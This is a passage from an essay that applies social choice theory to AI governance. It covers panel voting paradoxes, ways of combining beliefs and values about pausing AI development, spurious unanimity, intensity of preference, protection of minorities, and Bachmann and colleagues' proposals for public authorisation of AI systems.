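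| Panellist C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of a group can accept two premises and reject the conclusion that follows from them, even when every member reasons correctly. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) calls this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts. Two of three judges may find that a contract was valid, and two may find that the defendant broke it, but only one may find both and so hold him liable.

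Adding a question can put the majority's answers in conflict with a unanimous vote. The panel might also ask whether blocking the model would do any good, given that competitors may release similar ones. If A and B say yes and C says no, a majority accepts each of the three premises, but all three panellists vote against blocking.

List and Pettit proved that a different voting rule can't solve the problem in general. They showed that no procedure can accept any consistent set of individual judgements, treat all members and all questions alike, and always deliver a complete and consistent set of group judgements.

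A regulator could have the panel vote only on the premises and let the decision follow. The developer would then know which finding to challenge, and the regulator could apply the findings consistently to later cases. For example, it might rule in January that a certain level of hacking ability is dangerous and in June that a certain kind of monitoring is inadequate, then apply both rulings in September to a model with that ability and that monitoring. But voting on premises can block a release that most or even all of the panel would allow. It also encourages insincere votes, since Panellist A, who wants the release to go ahead, could secure it by denying that the model is dangerous.

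Voting only on the conclusion respects what the panellists want to happen, but the panel then can't publish majority findings that support its decision. Voting on the premises seems better for a decision to block a frontier model, because the developer may well contest that decision in court. The panel could still check the conclusion before finishing, and reopen a premise if the result surprised everyone.

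### Combining beliefs with values

The limit on risk in the first example was a question of value, while the panel's questions were mostly factual. Deciding whether to pause or continue AI development requires answering both kinds of question, because the decision depends on how likely various outcomes are and how good or bad they would be. In standard decision theory, a rational person multiplies each outcome's value by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total. One might expect a group to do the same after combining its members' probabilities in one step and their values in another.

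Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, studied groups that combine their members' beliefs separately from their preferences. They required the group to adopt any belief that all its members share, and never to choose an option when everyone prefers another. They proved that only a dictatorial way of combining beliefs, in which one person's probabilities become the group's, meets these requirements for every possible set of members.

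An example with invented numbers shows why. Nadia and Omar are deciding whether AI development should continue or pause. Leaving aside mass unemployment and extinction, both value continuing at 7 points more than pausing. Nadia sees an 80% chance of mass unemployment, which she values at −10, and no chance of extinction. Omar sees a 10% chance of extinction and no chance of mass unemployment, which he values at 0. Both value extinction at −80.

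| | Chance of mass unemployment | Its value | Chance of extinction | Its value | Total value of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 80% | −10 | 0% | −80 | −1 |
| Omar | 0% | 0 | 10% | −80 | −1 |
| Average | 40% | −5 | 5% | −80 | +1 |

Both want a pause, but an official who averages their probabilities and their values gets 7 − (0.4 × 5) − (0.05 × 80) = +1 and concludes that development should continue. The official averages Nadia's strong belief in unemployment separately from her strong dislike of it, and mixes each with Omar's indifference.

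This affects the proposal to let citizens set values while analysts estimate probabilities. The citizens' own beliefs about probabilities wouldn't count, so the analysts could reach a decision that every citizen opposes. That may be the right decision if the citizens are badly misinformed. It is harder to defend when the analysts disagree, as they do about extinction, because officials then have to choose how to combine the analysts' estimates.

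Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, showed that a group can be a rational agent, and remain one as it learns, if it accepts a weaker requirement to respect unanimity. The group has to take an ordinary weighted average of its members' values and a geometric average of their beliefs. The geometric average is found by multiplying the probabilities, taking a root and rescaling. If two analysts put the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, the ordinary average is about 1 in 200 and the geometric average is about 1 in 1,000.

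The geometric method gives great power to anyone who rules out an outcome. Nadia considers extinction impossible and Omar considers mass unemployment impossible, so their combined estimate would give both outcomes a probability of zero. An institution that used this method would have to forbid estimates of zero, but someone could get round the ban by answering one in a trillion.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

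Nadia and Omar's agreement may not deserve much weight. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, describes people in a poor country who all want a bridge to their richer, faster-changing neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to end their traditional way of life. The rest treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity and argues that a body offering to pay for the bridge shouldn't treat the agreement as a reason to build it. The agreement isn't a reason to refuse either. Because people's reasons conflict, their shared preference doesn't settle whether to build the bridge.

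Licensing of AI developers could attract the same kind of support. One person may back it because she wants to slow AI down and thinks licensing will do that, while another may back it because he wants to speed AI up and thinks licensing will do so by protecting the largest companies from competition. Whatever licensing does to the pace of development, one of them will regret supporting it. *Philippe Mongin*, a memorial article, describes two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident. Two governments might likewise both prefer an AI race to a treaty because each expects to win.

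Nadia and Omar's case is less clear-cut, since a pause might protect both jobs and lives. But they agree only because they estimate the probabilities differently. If both adopted the average probabilities, Nadia would still oppose continuing, with a total of −1, while Omar would favour it, with a total of +3. They would also disagree about the details of a pause. Nadia might end it once workers had secure incomes, and Omar only once researchers could keep advanced systems under control. A large coalition for a pause could therefore split as soon as someone drafted the law.

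Mongin considered a rule that would respect unanimous preferences only when people also agree on which outcomes are more likely and which are better. He found that this rule avoids the mathematical conflict but still fails in some cases, because people may share a belief that their combined evidence refutes. His example uses coloured balls drawn from an urn, but a similar problem could arise in AI auditing. Suppose a model has two safeguards, each of which fails independently in about 1 in 100 cases, and the model is dangerous only if both fail. Two teams inspect one safeguard each. Each team finds its own safeguard broken but expects the other to work, so both teams report a 99% chance that the model is safe, even though both safeguards are broken and the model is dangerous.

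If the teams had shared their findings before reporting, they would have discovered the problem immediately. Panels and assemblies should therefore exchange evidence before voting, and record their reasons as well as their votes. These steps don't fully solve the problem. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, argue that when people have only a range of probabilities, spurious unanimity can arise even if they all accept the same range.

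A regulator who demanded a common justification might also lose a useful safety rule, because compromises often pass when nobody insists on one. Mongin noted that spurious majorities are familiar in Western democracies, and he didn't think that spurious agreement among voters undermined democratic sovereignty. A vote can authorise a law even when its supporters disagree about what the law is for, but their disagreement makes the vote weaker evidence that the law will do what any of them want.

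### Strength of feeling

Neither a ballot nor a ranking shows how much people care. If a faster release would slightly benefit 60 people and leave another 40 without a livelihood, the 60 win the vote. On a scale where each winner gains 1 point and each loser loses 5, the group as a whole is 140 points worse off.

Arrow deliberately left such numbers out. He thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, since each exists only in that person's mind. But most people would agree that losing a livelihood is worse than waiting a month for a better chatbot. Officials can use rough comparisons like this without measuring utility exactly, although they will disagree about closer cases.

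One remedy is to let people give each option a score or a grade. This gets around Arrow's theorem because it collects more information than a ranking does. It also gives people a reason to exaggerate, since someone who mildly prefers licensing can give it the top score and everything else zero to help it win.

Giving each voter a fixed number of votes to spread over many issues, as Goodin and Tanasoca proposed, discourages exaggeration because extra votes on one issue leave fewer for the others. But few voters rank AI among their top issues, so most would use their votes on other issues and leave AI policy to those who care about it most, including developers' employees and campaigners for a halt. Measuring intensity this way would then bring back some of the imbalance found in stakeholder negotiations.

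### Protecting minorities

A minority can lose every vote even when majorities are consistent. For example, a regulator might ask the public to choose five safety tests from a list of 20. If 60% of voters want tests for cyberattacks and 40% want tests for discrimination, and everyone votes for five tests of the kind they prefer, the tests for cyberattacks take all five places. A proportional method would give three places to the larger group and two to the smaller. Bachmann and colleagues recommend proportional methods for choosing the measures that a system has to satisfy. However, these methods leave less room for tests that most people consider more important.

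One proposal is fairness over time, under which a group that makes up a tenth of the stakeholders should be able to influence at least a tenth of the decisions. This suits a long series of modest choices, such as which data developers may use for training, but not a decision that could end in extinction, because nobody could compensate the losers in a later round.

For a single high-stakes choice, a limited veto works better. Under Moulin's proportional veto, a group can strike out a share of the options roughly equal to its share of the voters. Bachmann and colleagues mention it as a way to choose a model's design. With ten proposed limits on catastrophic risk, a group of just over 30% of voters could rule out the three loosest. This protects the minority from the results it fears most without letting it dictate the outcome. But the protection depends on which options are listed. If a developer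 listed only loose limits, striking out the worst three would achieve little.

Methods that look only at preferences also leave out differences in wealth and past burdens. Suppose a government moves a risky AI test site from a poor town to a rich one. The poor town is pleased and the rich one objects. If it moves a site in the other direction, one town is again pleased and the other objects, so a method that counts only preferences has to treat the two moves alike. Anyone who thinks the first move is fairer needs information about wealth and past burdens too. Officials can take it into account by setting a legal minimum of protection for every group, though this sometimes means overruling a majority.

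### What social choice theory offers AI governance

Bachmann and colleagues apply social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences, to the whole process of building an AI system. They identify decisions that affected people could share in, including whether to build the system at all, what data to train it on, what values to train into it, and what sources it consults once in use. They use "stakeholder" for everyone affected, including the general public.

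Bachmann and colleagues' proposal for authorising a system is the most relevant to frontier AI. Before development begins, people would state their minimum requirements for accepting a system. A proportional vote would select the measures, a median would set the threshold for each, and the finished system would have to meet those thresholds. Bachmann and colleagues expect disputes about whether a system has really passed and would allow a second collective decision to settle them.

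They know of no method that selects measures and thresholds together and guarantees fairness. This gap is serious because someone may accept a loose limit on one danger only if the limit on another is strict. Separate votes could produce a combination nobody would have chosen, as happened with the three safeguards.

Bachmann and colleagues also propose testing whether people benefit from taking part. Under some voting methods, a person can get a worse result by voting than by staying at home. The test would run an AI system many times with and without each person's stated preferences, and count how often including them made the outcome worse for that person. A regulator could use the test to expose a developer that collected public input and then ignored it or used it against the people who gave it. Nobody has yet built the benchmarks the test would need.

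Much of the proposal depends on political choices that can't be made mathematically. Bachmann and colleagues don't specify who the stakeholders are, how much weight each group should get or how people without technical knowledge can form and express useful preferences. They suggest that a deliberative council with expert advisers could set the weights. But someone would first have to decide who sits on the council and how it votes, which raises the same questions. A legislature could keep these questions from recurring by specifying the council's membership in law, but any unfairness in the legislature's own elections would then carry over to the council.

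General-purpose models create another difficulty. Bachmann and colleagues want a separate authorisation for each use of a system, which would be manageable for software that screens job applications. But a frontier model has countless uses, and some of the worst dangers, such as an escape during testing, can arise before anyone has used it for any of them. The public would have to authorise the model itself, which would require comparing benefits and dangers from very different uses.
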